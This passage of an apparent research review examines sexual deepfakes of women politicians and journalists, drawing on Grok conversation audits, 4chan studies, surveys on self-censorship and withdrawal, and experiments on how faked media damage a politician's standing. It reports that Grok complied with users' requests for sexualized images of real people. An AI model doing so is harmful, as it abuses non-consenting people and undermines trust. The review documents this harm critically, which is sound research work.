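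Many of the sites also operate from outside the politician's country. A French law may discourage a man in Lyon from posting a fake, but it has much less power over someone abroad who builds a page about a French deputy. Countries where several politicians have already been targeted may also be more likely to pass a law, which would make laws appear to go with higher exposure. Comparing countries at a single moment cannot separate these explanations. Searching for the same names on the same sites before and after a law takes effect would be a better test, especially if researchers did the same in a country that passed no law. For now, neither the earlier result nor the later one is strong evidence about whether bans deter anyone.

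### What users asked Grok for

Suzanne Kröger, a Dutch politician whom Shultz identified in the July audit, called the findings deeply disturbing but pointed out that politicians are only a fraction of the women who face this abuse. An audit of legislators cannot test her point because it covers no one else. Other researchers have instead studied the people who make the fakes and whom they target.

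In early 2026, Fontana and colleagues sampled 50,041 image conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into X. An AI model that reads both text and pictures flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher, working alone to limit how many people had to see the material, checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the sample. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without them the figure is 2.94 per cent.

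The targets were fairly varied:

| Role of the target | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

Politicians made up 5.3 per cent of targets, or 97 of about 1,800. They are a tiny part of any population, so users picked them far more often than chance would suggest. But the labels are unreliable. An AI model assigned them, and when two people labelled a sample of 200 targets and settled their disagreements, the model agreed with them only 52 per cent of the time. Most of the errors mixed up private individuals, content creators and "other", so the figure for politicians may be more accurate than the rest.

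That figure is not specific to women politicians, though. About 19 per cent of targets looked like men, a much larger share than in the site audits. The third most frequently named target was a male head of state, who came up in 20 conversations. If the model labelled him a politician each time, he alone makes up about a fifth of that category. Some of these requests, such as one to put a president in a bunny costume, seem closer to eighteenth-century caricature than to pornography, though the subject did not agree to that either.

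Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases accounted for about a fifth of those cases, so the shares would have shifted if one of the nine had taken a particular interest in actresses or members of parliament. The study covers only public requests, so it does not show whom people choose when they use Grok in private.

### The January 2026 estimate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in the 11 days after X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Grok generated about 4.6 million images in total over that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images and sorted them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's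 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to the total.

A random sample of that size is accurate to within about one percentage point, so the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the images were sorted correctly. In the later study of Grok on X, the human checker rejected more than four in ten of the conversations that the AI model had flagged. The Center's error rate may be much lower, because whether a picture is sexualized is a simpler question.

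The New York Times (2026) separately estimated 41 per cent, or 1.8 million images, counting only images of women. The Center's three million also include men and an estimated 23,000 images of children. The Independent reports the Center's figure for women as almost two million, which is close to the Times estimate.

Both estimates are based on finished images, which do not show whether the person depicted exists or consented, so neither is a count of sexual deepfakes. Shultz's July audit nevertheless repeats the three million figure as "non-consensual deepfakes", and many of the images probably were, given the feature's purpose. The estimate does not include a share for politicians or journalists.

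X tightened its restrictions with technical blocks on 14 January, but comparing the 65 per cent from January with the 3 per cent from February and March cannot show whether the restrictions worked, because the two figures measure different things. The Center counted any sexualized image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok had produced it. Fontana and colleagues say they lack comparable data from before the restrictions and so cannot tell whether the rate went up or down.

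### Forums

Two studies of 4chan, a forum where almost everyone posts anonymously, disagree about whom its users target. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from threads on one 4chan board between June and November 2025. They analysed only the text, not the images. They labelled 400 posts by hand and used these to train software that labelled the rest. The software found 6,098 posts asking for fakes of celebrities and only 190 asking for fakes of private people. Guides that users shared in the threads linked to 156 model files, each adapted to produce one person's likeness, which covered 141 celebrities, all women.

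Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a different 4chan board, one for requests, between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Using software, they identified 24,105 fakes, about a third of them videos, among nearly 50,000 media files. A second program sorted the people in the fakes into celebrities and non-celebrities. Non-celebrities made up 55.8 per cent, and requests for them outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

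Cui and colleagues describe this as a major shift, since earlier studies had put non-celebrities at 4.7 per cent. Part of the shift comes from the choice of site, because the earlier research looked at a large deepfake site, closed in May 2025, that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. Fakes of ordinary people have surely become more common as the number of pictures needed has fallen, but these two percentages are not enough to tell by how much. The disagreement with Medeiros and colleagues has a similar cause. People used the threads in that study to exchange tools, and most of the shared files happened to be for celebrities. People went to the board Cui and colleagues studied to ask for pictures of a particular person, often someone they knew.

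Medeiros and colleagues also collected 78,308 Reddit posts and comments from the same months. They studied advertising in this material rather than targets, because the discussions were too mixed for their software to classify. About 4.7 per cent of the posts mentioned a commercial nudifier, and two-thirds of those included a referral link that could earn the poster free credits. This advertising helps explain how people find the tools.

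### Politicians and journalists among the targets

Neither 4chan study gives a share for politicians. Medeiros and colleagues had no category for them, and Cui and colleagues counted them as celebrities, along with actors, athletes and anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Cui's team used software that identified celebrities by recognising them, so it would probably class a prime minister as a celebrity but a town councillor as a private person. The software agreed with human labels for 88 per cent of 100 test images, but the number of councillors it classed as private people is unknown.

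The 5.3 per cent on X is therefore the only share for politicians that any of these studies measured, and it includes men. None measured a share for journalists. In the X data, a television presenter might count as a celebrity, a content creator or "other". Reporters Without Borders' list of targeted journalists cannot supply a share either, because it collects known cases and has no total to divide them by.

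A site audit of journalists would be possible, but researchers would first have to compile a list of names, because the press has no equivalent of a parliament's published list of members. They could use a year of bylines from a country's main newspapers and broadcasters, but this would leave out many freelancers, such as Rana Ayyub.

Candidates would be easier to study because electoral authorities publish their names before each vote. A search for sexual deepfakes before and after a campaign would include the women who lost.

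## Surveys and interviews: self-censorship and withdrawal

A site audit can find a politician's name on a website, but researchers have to ask her to learn whether she knows about the page and how she reacted. The usual worry is that abuse pushes women out of public life. A woman may say less, think about leaving, leave, or never stand for office. Surveys are reasonably good at measuring self-censorship and thoughts of leaving, because the women affected are still in public life and can be asked.

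### Who answered the UN Women survey

UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of journalists, human rights defenders, activists and writers. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 641 women in 119 countries, who responded between 27 August and 13 November 2025. The survey did not include politicians as a group, so the results bear more on journalists like Rana Ayyub than on politicians like Cara Hunter.

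About 70 per cent of the women had experienced online violence in their work, which can include insults, threats, the publication of private details and faked images. The women were then asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of it had involved AI. Of the 558 who answered, 23.8 per cent said yes. The share was 30 per cent among writers and other public communicators, 28 per cent among human rights defenders and activists, and 19 per cent among journalists.

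In a second report from the same survey, also titled *Tipping point*, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that 6 per cent of the women, or about 38, had faced "deepfakes or manipulated images/video". At least two-thirds of those who reported AI-assisted abuse must therefore have meant something else, perhaps automated accounts or machine-written threats. Many could only guess whether AI was involved, since an insult written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person.

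The 6 per cent may also include images that were not sexual or not made with AI. The answer option covered ordinary editing as well as AI and did not mention sex, so it would include a doctored picture of a reporter holding a party's flag. The researchers' summary of findings nevertheless describes these women as "deepfaked". Public communicators reported such images most often (12 of 124, or nearly 10 per cent), followed by human rights defenders and activists (8 per cent) and journalists (16 of 353, or just under 5 per cent). Twelve per cent chose a separate option, the sharing of personal images without consent, which also covered pictures that were not sexual.

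The researchers used purposive sampling, looking for particular kinds of people instead of drawing names at random. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) sent the questionnaire through networks they trusted, and the researchers also used snowballing, in which recipients pass a survey on to colleagues. This made sense because there is no list of the world's women activists, and an open link would have let abusers answer too. But without a list, nobody can say how many women saw the invitation or how those who ignored it differ from those who replied. Women who have been attacked may be overrepresented, since an attack may be the reason a woman is in touch with a press safety group.

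The questionnaire was also long, and only 874 of the 1,588 people of all genders who answered the first question completed the 50 questions that the analysis required. Those with the most to report may have been the most willing to finish. Posetti and colleagues state that the results "are not generalizable", although they think many of the patterns may apply more widely. The 6 per cent therefore applies only to the women surveyed and does not estimate the share among women in public life.

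### Saying less

Online violence had led 41 per cent of the women to censor themselves on social media and 19 per cent to do so at work. Among journalists, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. All three professional groups had a higher rate of self-censorship on social media than the women as a whole. This is possible because women could choose more than one profession, so someone who was both a journalist and an activist counted in both groups.

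The survey repeated questions from ICFJ's *The Chilling*, a study based on a 2020 survey in which 30 per cent of 714 women journalists said they censored themselves on social media. In 2025 the figure was 45 per cent of 351, a rise of 15 percentage points, which Posetti and colleagues also describe as a 50 per cent increase. They used a two-proportion z-test to estimate that a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times if two random samples came from populations with the same rate.

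The test makes it very unlikely that the difference between the surveys is due to chance in small samples. But neither sample was random, so the test can't rule out that a different kind of woman answered the second time. The organisers invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in further research, so some women may have answered both. The comparison still treats the respondents as two separate groups and does not track individuals.

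The two groups seem fairly alike, since the share of women journalists who had experienced online violence rose only from 73 to 75 per cent. A sample that had simply drawn in more targeted women should have shown a larger increase. But the share who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence doubled, from 20 to 42 per cent. Either the abuse became more serious over those five years or the second survey attracted more of the serious cases. Self-censorship probably increased, though perhaps by less than 15 points.

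Faked images can explain only a small part of the increase. Sixteen of the journalists reported a deepfake or manipulated image, while about 159 reported censoring themselves on social media. Even if all sixteen censored themselves because of the image, they would be only a tenth of that group and account for less than five points of the 15-point increase. Fear of being faked may also lead women who have never been targeted this way to censor themselves, but the survey measured how respondents had reacted to violence they had experienced.

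"Self-censorship" also covers very different losses, since a woman who stops arguing with strangers and one who drops an investigation can both report it. An Indian environmental journalist told the researchers that she and her colleagues had begun to withdraw from investigative work. Right-wing groups had called her a traitor online, and local activists stirred up by the posts had confronted her relatives. The 2020 survey was more specific, finding that 20 per cent of women journalists had withdrawn from all online interaction and 38 per cent had made themselves less visible, for example by asking to come off air or by using a pseudonym.

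Some women said less because the police suggested it. A quarter of the women in the 2025 survey had reported online violence to the police, and 24 per cent of those said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects, moving to a less visible role or taking leave from their careers. The SDLP gave Hunter similar advice for a different reason. Both kinds of advice put the burden on the target rather than the attacker.

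### Thinking about leaving

Some of the most detailed figures on politicians come from Germany. HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025) (roughly "Attacked and Left Alone") reports a study that the Technical University of Munich carried out with HateAid, which campaigns against online abuse. Between 27 April and 21 October 2024, 1,114 politically active people filled in an online questionnaire. The researchers contacted people by email, by telephone and at events such as party conferences, and parties forwarded the link to members. About two-thirds of respondents were politicians, most of them local, and the rest were activists, academics, journalists, influencers and other party members. HateAid states that the results are not representative.

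Of the 571 women, 362 had experienced what the study calls digital violence, and so had 287 of the 543 men. The following figures cover only these people:

| Reported by people who had experienced digital violence | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Limited their use of social media | 66% | 53% |
| Considered, at least sometimes, avoiding positions that attract such abuse | 49% | 30% |
| Considered changing position or working outside party politics | 30% | 17% |
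| Feared that fake nudes or intimate images of them would appear online | 25% | 13% |
| Considered leaving their current political engagement | 22% | 10% |

HateAid's 66 per cent is a share of only the women who had experienced abuse, which explains most of the difference from the 41 per cent in the UN Women survey. Of all the women who took part in HateAid's survey, about 42 per cent had limited their use of social media. Likewise, the 22 per cent who considered leaving were about 80 women, or 14 per cent of all participants.

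HateAid paraphrases its questions, and the paraphrases do not always match. Its summary describes the 22 per cent as having considered withdrawing completely from political work, but the results chapter describes them as having considered leaving their *current* political engagement. A councillor who would rather run a local campaign group could say yes to the second without wanting to leave politics. An activist or academic who said yes might have no office to leave. HateAid's English summary, *Under attack & abandoned* (2025), describes the 49 per cent as women who thought about "stepping back from their position". In the German text, they had considered not taking on exposed positions, which is closer to not standing for office than to leaving it.

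The gap between women and men is probably more reliable than either percentage. If people upset by abuse were more likely to fill in the questionnaire, both figures would be too high, but this would explain the gap only if the effect were much stronger for women. The type of abuse also differed. Almost a quarter of the affected women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3 per cent of the men, while men more often received threats of other physical violence.

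The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, has asked sitting members similar questions. *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026) reports answers from 519 members of parliament, most of them in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands. In a separate global survey, 115 of 3,390 randomly selected members answered. Because of hostility from the public, 33 had considered making fewer public statements, 20 not running for office and 8 resigning. These figures include men. The IPU's press release (2026) goes further, saying that members "sometimes quit or decline to run again". Some surely do, but the figures come from a question about what members had considered.

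### Leaving

Far fewer people leave a job than consider leaving. In the ICFJ's 2020 survey, 4 per cent of the women journalists (about 29) had quit a job because of online violence, and 2 per cent (about 14) had left journalism altogether. Both figures are probably too low, because the survey was aimed at women journalists, and a woman who had left the profession was less likely to receive the questionnaire or to think it was meant for her.

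Interviews give a better idea of how women come to leave public life. One journalist and community organiser told the UN Women researchers that she had resigned in December 2023, unable to cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge. For the German study, interviewers spoke for about an hour each with twelve women who had experienced digital violence, nine of them politicians. A federal politician said she was going to resign and no longer wanted to be so exposed to the public or active in a party. The interviewers had approached 34 women, and those who agreed to talk may have had more to say than the rest. Twelve interviews can show that abuse contributes to resignations, but not how often.

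Counting departures would not be enough either, because politicians leave for many reasons. HateAid cites a 2024 survey of German mayors and district heads in which 28 per cent did not intend to stand again. They mentioned age, workload and lack of appreciation as well as hostility. In another 2024 survey, of volunteer mayors, 28 per cent of those who had faced hostility had seriously considered leaving politics because they feared for their own or their family's safety. The matching percentages are a coincidence, and neither measures how many politicians hostility drove out, because the first includes people who were ready to retire and the second includes people who may never leave.

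Surveys of candidates have an advantage over surveys of members because they include people who lost. Bergia and Weinberg cite a survey of 1,495 candidates in the 2017 British general election, about a third of whom had experienced harassment, and one of 1,179 Norwegian candidates in 2021, nearly half of whom had experienced some form of violence, mostly online. Researchers could check the official candidate lists at the next election to see who stood again. This would measure what people did rather than what they say they might do, but it would still leave out anyone who never became a candidate.

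### Never standing

The German researchers included people outside politics partly to find out whether abuse discourages them from entering it. Of the activists, academics, journalists and others in the sample, 75 per cent had thought about taking on more political responsibility. Of this group's members who had experienced abuse, 45 per cent had considered turning down positions that attract it, compared with 38 per cent of affected politicians. One interviewee, a state-level politician, had acted on this and dropped her candidacy for deputy leader of her party in the state.

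This is evidence that people consider limiting their ambitions because of abuse. It is weaker evidence about women who never enter politics, since everyone in the study was already politically active and received the questionnaire at a party conference. The study would have missed, for example, a student who chose another career after seeing a local councillor abused.

HateAid also cites a representative German survey of the wider public, published in February 2024. More than half of internet users said that because of online hate they stated their political views less often, joined fewer discussions or worded their posts more carefully. People who had been attacked themselves withdrew the most. Withdrawing from online discussion is not the same as deciding not to run for office, though people who avoid political arguments online are perhaps unlikely to run.

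It is plausible that sexual fakes keep young women from standing for office, but there is much less evidence for this than for the claim that abuse makes women already in public life more guarded. Institutions often state the effect on candidacy as a fact. According to DW, a European Parliament briefing of November 2025 describes the causes of women's underrepresentation in politics as complex, but singles out violence against politically active women because it deters many from entering politics. That may well be true, but Bergia and Weinberg are more cautious. They write that recent studies suggest online intimidation can discourage women's political ambitions, and they call for urgent further research. They also cite a figure that 50 per cent of young women in Europe report gender-based abuse online, but this doesn't measure how many gave up on a political career. An experiment on political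 ambition found no effect.

### Separating sexual fakes from other abuse

None of these percentages applies to sexual deepfakes alone. HateAid's term "digital violence" includes insults, threats, stalking and leaked photographs as well as deepfakes, and most of the abuse its respondents reported was about their political positions. The figure for fear of fake nudes comes closest to measuring deepfakes alone, but the question also covered genuine intimate images published without consent. The IPU's *60% of women MPs from Asia-Pacific report online gender-based violence* (2025) describes confidential interviews with 150 women members of parliament and parliamentary staff in 33 countries, and its headline figure also covers many kinds of sexist abuse.

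In its 2026 study, the IPU asked separately about the circulation of sexual images. One of 159 members in Argentina and four of the 115 in the global survey reported it. The question did not distinguish genuine images from fakes, and five people are too few to show whether such images made anyone more likely to resign. The numbers are low partly because a member can only report images she knows about.

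In the twelve German interviews, the women talked about many kinds of abuse at once. A journalist described people posting photographs of her at events with calls to kill her. A federal politician described pictures of her in far-right forums, with comments that she was fat and ugly. Interviews like these can show what role images play in a longer campaign, but the woman herself would find it hard to say how much of her exhaustion came from the pictures. HateAid's chief executive, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, says more specifically that women politicians increasingly tell the organisation they are considering leaving because of rape threats and sexualizing deepfakes. HateAid hears from many targets, so her account is worth taking seriously, but it is a campaigner's impression, she gives no count, and she combines the fakes with the threats.

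Researchers could make some progress by asking women about each kind of abuse separately, including when it happened and what they changed afterwards. They would need a very large sample, because in a group like the UN Women respondents, about 60 in 1,000 women would have faced any manipulated image, and fewer would have faced a sexual one. Most of those women would also have faced insults and threats.

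### The missing comparison group

A woman who has been abused and thinks about quitting might have thought about it anyway, because of long hours, low pay or a row with her party. To find out how much the abuse adds, researchers need to ask the same question of similar women who have not been abused. The Munich researchers had 209 such women in their sample, but their figures on quitting cover only women who had experienced abuse. Asking people whether abuse made them think of leaving also names abuse as the cause, so the question doesn't apply to women who have not experienced it.

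*Aggressionen und Gewalt gegen Politiker\*innen* (2025) is a survey by KFN, a criminological research institute in Lower Saxony. KFN invited 22,264 German politicians, including a random sample from local councils, and analysed 1,479 questionnaires completed between May 2024 and February 2025. It asked both attacked and never-attacked politicians whether they had thought about withdrawing from politics in the previous six months, so the two groups could be compared. Those who had experienced aggression had thought about it more often, a statistically significant difference that KFN classed as small.

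They also asked attacked politicians whether they had changed their political activity as a result. Seventy per cent had not, 20 per cent had reduced it and 11 per cent had increased it. One interviewee described sometimes becoming defiant and putting in even more time. Any estimate based only on people who pull back will miss those who become more active.

These results count against the most dramatic claims about abuse driving politicians out of parliament, but they are weak evidence about the effects of sexual fakes. About two-thirds of the respondents were men, most were local politicians, and only 8 per cent had ever experienced any sexualized aggression in their work. An attack on a woman's sexual reputation may affect her much more than a slashed tyre or an insult at a council meeting.

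Even with a comparison group, it can remain unclear whether abuse makes politicians want to quit. Politicians who have escaped abuse are probably less visible. If visible politicians are also more ambitious, they may put up with more before they think of quitting, and the comparison will make abuse look less harmful than it is. Someone already fed up with politics may remember more hostile incidents, which would make abuse look more harmful than it is. KFN's published results come from the first round of a survey designed to follow people over time, and later rounds may help show whether the attacks or the wish to leave came first.

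Researchers could also use the site audits to build a comparison. They could check how many of the 138 women in national parliaments whom Shultz found on the sites stand at the next election, then compare them with women of similar age, seniority and party who did not appear on the sites. This study would not depend on anyone answering a questionnaire, but it would detect only a fairly large effect. If a quarter of women members normally stood down, the rate among the 138 would have to be roughly eight percentage points higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the smaller group with live images, it would have to be about 14 points higher.

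### Too low or too high

Surveys of women in public life may understate the harm because the women who suffered most have already left. Suppose that for every 100 abused women still in German politics, ten others had quit because of the abuse. If 22 of the 100 had considered leaving, then 32 of the 110 had considered leaving or left, which is 29 per cent instead of 22. Nobody knows how many women have quit because of abuse, so the correction could be much smaller or larger. Some women who stay may also avoid a long questionnaire about an experience they would rather forget, and sexual humiliation is probably harder to report than an insult.

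The same surveys may overstate the harm, because people who have been attacked have more reason to answer. KFN's researchers expect this of their own survey, which had a usable response rate of 6.6 per cent. Weighting can correct for too many responses from members of state parliaments, but not for too many from people who care about the subject. In the weighted results, 61 per cent of politicians had experienced aggression or violence at some point in their careers. If those politicians were twice as likely to take part as the others, the true figure would be about 44 per cent. Bergia and Weinberg give the same warning about their global survey, which about 3 per cent of the selected members answered.

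Both errors can occur in the same survey, because they mostly affect different figures. Keen respondents inflate the reported share of women who have faced abuse, while missing women who have left lowers the reported share of abused women who withdraw. The first error is probably larger in a survey with very few replies, and the second matters more in any figure about resignations. Keen respondents may also inflate the figures for self-censorship and thoughts of leaving, if the women hurt most by the abuse are the most likely to answer.

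Later reports can repeat a percentage without mentioning that it came from a small sample. A 2016 IPU study found that 82 per cent of the women members of parliament who took part had experienced psychological violence. HateAid's report cites this percentage without saying how many women that was out of. Bergia and Weinberg give the sample size as 55.

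## Experiments: what a faked sexual image does to a politician's standing

Experiments can separate the effect of sexual fakes from that of the insults and threats that usually come with them, which surveys cannot easily do. Researchers randomly assign participants to see either a fake or something else. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the fake is the likely cause. But the setting is artificial, because participants usually look at one or two items on a screen and then say how they would vote, rather than actually voting.

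Researchers cannot make a sexual fake of a serving politician and show it to hundreds of participants without committing the abuse they are studying. Experiments with sexual images therefore tend to use invented people, while those with real politicians tend to fake speeches instead. So the most important case, a sexual fake of a candidate whom voters already know, is almost untested.

### An explicit image of an invented politician

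The preprint *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They showed 1,904 Americans a mock social media feed containing a picture of a fictitious politician, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. The picture was sexually explicit, private, or a control image. Participants who saw the explicit image liked the politician less, gave lower ratings for trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and were less willing to vote for the politician. The damage was greater for male politicians than for female politicians, which the researchers had not expected.

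An invented politician has no record, no party workers and no history of answering letters, so one picture makes up much of what a participant knows about them. A sitting member with ten years in the constituency might lose less standing.

The image did not measurably reduce participants' own political ambition. This counts against the strongest claims that fakes deter people from standing, but the test is not very sensitive. Few adults want to hold office in the first place, so there is little ambition to reduce. The worry is also mainly about women who see another woman attacked. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the six versions, about 320 people saw each one, perhaps 160 of them women. A comparison between two groups of 160 would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and an effect of that size could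 still matter across a whole country.

Susanna Gibson, a Virginia Democrat, narrowly lost a race for the state legislature after a Republican operative gave The Washington Post recordings of sexually explicit livestreams by her and her husband. Someone had recorded the livestreams without the couple's consent. In the following months, young women told Gibson they were afraid to run because someone might use intimate images against them, The Markup reports. The recordings of Gibson were genuine, and women who were not deterred had little reason to contact her. But those who contacted her had seen a real candidate lose, which probably makes more of an impression than a picture of someone who does not exist.

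### Video against text

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested whether a fake's medium affects how much it harms a politician. The 2,085 participants saw fake material implying that an innocent, fictitious politician was involved in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. Dan used several messages, so the results do not depend on one clip. Fake videos substantially damaged participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward the politician. AI-made videos did no more damage than conventionally edited ones, and text-only fakes did no detectable damage.

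The finding about editing suggests that whether someone used AI on the video of Cara Hunter made little difference to her voters. The finding about text is harder to accept, given how long people have used written sexual slander and how much governments have paid to suppress it. Other experiments do not clearly support it either. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. They measured belief, whereas Dan measured the effect on the politician, so they could both be right if video does more damage at the same level of belief.

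*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) found damage to the politicians' standing, but video was not consistently more damaging than text. The researchers asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing fakes he could. The 443 participants, all living in Ireland, saw an invented scandal about one of two real politicians, Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of those who read the story as text later "remembered" the event, compared with 14 per cent for the student's audio and video and 25 per cent for a better video made with a paid service.

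The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. By Hedrih's figures, the fakes about Harris reduced participants' willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent for the paid video and 31 per cent for audio, but Murphy and colleagues themselves give a maximum of 20 per cent. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Participants were split across two stories and several formats, so each group was small and the percentages are imprecise.

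A text shown in an experiment is also a weak substitute for a rumour. Participants read one paragraph once, with no particular source, while people in Hunter's constituency could hear the story from a cousin and then again at work. Dan's result does not show that a whispering campaign is harmless.

### Damage without belief

Viewers can think less of a politician after watching a video they do not believe. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine political address and others a manipulated one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch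 one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma delivered an extreme speech against immigrants. The researchers questioned participants at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

Viewers found both fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that it fell most among the politician's supporters, because opponents' opinion was already too low to fall much further. Most of the damage had gone by the end of the week.

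*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports a similar result from Austria, where 802 people were each shown one of four clips of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was a genuine interview about Christian values in Europe. The others used a misleading caption, ordinary editing or a deepfake to suggest that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees from Ukraine. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the credibility of the deepfake at 2.37 and the genuine clip at 3.78. They rated her integrity at 3.54 after the deepfake and 4.06 after the genuine clip, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The edited clip and the misleading caption did not lower her integrity ratings by a statistically significant amount.

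The deepfake may have lowered her ratings by less than that gap. Participants rated her only after watching, and the comparison group had just seen her speak thoughtfully about peace, which may have raised their opinion of her. An additional analysis found the deepfake hurt her most among people who opposed immigration. Weikmann and colleagues think this is because it showed her supporting Ukrainian refugees, so these viewers may have disliked the policy more than the supposed discrimination.

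Even so, two research teams in three countries found the same thing, which makes the result hard to dismiss. It also fits the old experiment about the girl who did not slap her brother. None of these fakes was sexual, but there is no obvious reason why a sexual image would be easier to put out of mind than a strange speech about refugees.

If the effect fades as quickly in a real campaign, a clip might do a candidate little harm if voters watched it once, three weeks before polling day, but could do much more if they watched it on the last weekend. Voters may see a clip more than once, however, and American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, although they found it no more believable. A clip that circulates in a town's group chats for three weeks may therefore keep renewing the damage.

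Experimenters also show the fake to everyone in a group. In an election, perhaps one voter in ten sees it, and some of those would never have voted for the candidate. The fall in voting intention in an experiment is therefore far larger than the loss a candidate should expect across a constituency.

### Whether a fact-check repairs the damage

Dan found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician and sometimes removed it. Hameleers and colleagues found that a point-by-point fact-check shown straight after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not restore their opinion of Pelosi or Buma. A warning beforehand with general tips on spotting false news did almost nothing.

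The most likely explanation for the difference is that viewers believed the fakes to different degrees before any correction. Dan's participants had never heard of the politician and had no particular reason to doubt the scandal, so the harm probably depended on believing it, and the correction removed most of the harm along with the belief. Viewers of the Pelosi video already suspected that it was fake, so the fact-check added little to what they knew and could not remove a reaction that did not depend on belief.

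Whether the politicians were real or invented may matter in another way. Someone who learns that a story about a stranger is false has no reason to dislike the stranger, but people who learn the same about a famous politician still have their other feelings about her, and the fake may have brought the bad ones to mind. The content also differed, since Dan tested ordinary scandals and Hameleers and colleagues tested speeches so out of character that viewers found them odd. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

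Warnings before a video seem to work partially. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, American participants watched a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning that it was impossible to say:

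| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's influence. The remaining influence is surprising because a video known to be fake is not evidence of guilt. Even people who said they believed the warning tended to rely on the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the exercise as a story in which a confession is a clue. The official is fictional, so there is no true answer about his guilt. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

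*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a related attempt to strengthen warnings. Before watching a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused someone, some participants heard a voice-over that undermined the witness's credibility, and others heard one that supported it. Undermining the witness did not make the warning more effective.

These results suggest that a candidate should want a fact-check, which helped a lot in Dan's experiment, the only one of these that combined a sex scandal with a correction. But a video that *suggests* a sex scandal is different from an explicit picture. If the main harm comes from the depiction, as Mahr argues, a fact-check should do less for a woman when voters have seen a faked nude image of her. Participants also read the correction because researchers showed it to them, whereas someone who receives a clip on WhatsApp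 may never see the article that disproves it.

Murphy and colleagues told participants exactly which stories were false, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This is some evidence that thorough corrections work, but the effects of the Pelosi and Buma videos mostly faded within a week anyway, so the passage of time may explain part of the result.

### Saying "that is fake"

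A politician can also respond personally to a faked image, but researchers have mostly studied politicians who falsely call genuine evidence a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". They coined the term because they expected deepfakes to make these lies more believable.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments conducted between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a video of one of four real scandals, mostly involving offensive remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation or a deepfake. One version said that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Other participants read an apology, a plain denial or no reply.

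The false claim worked against written reports. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a Brookings Institution commentary by the same researchers, gives figures from one of the experiments. After reading about the scandal, 44 per cent of participants said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read the false claim. The claim did better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, and it worked even on supporters of the other party. It mostly failed against video, helping in only one study and only when the politician blamed opponents.

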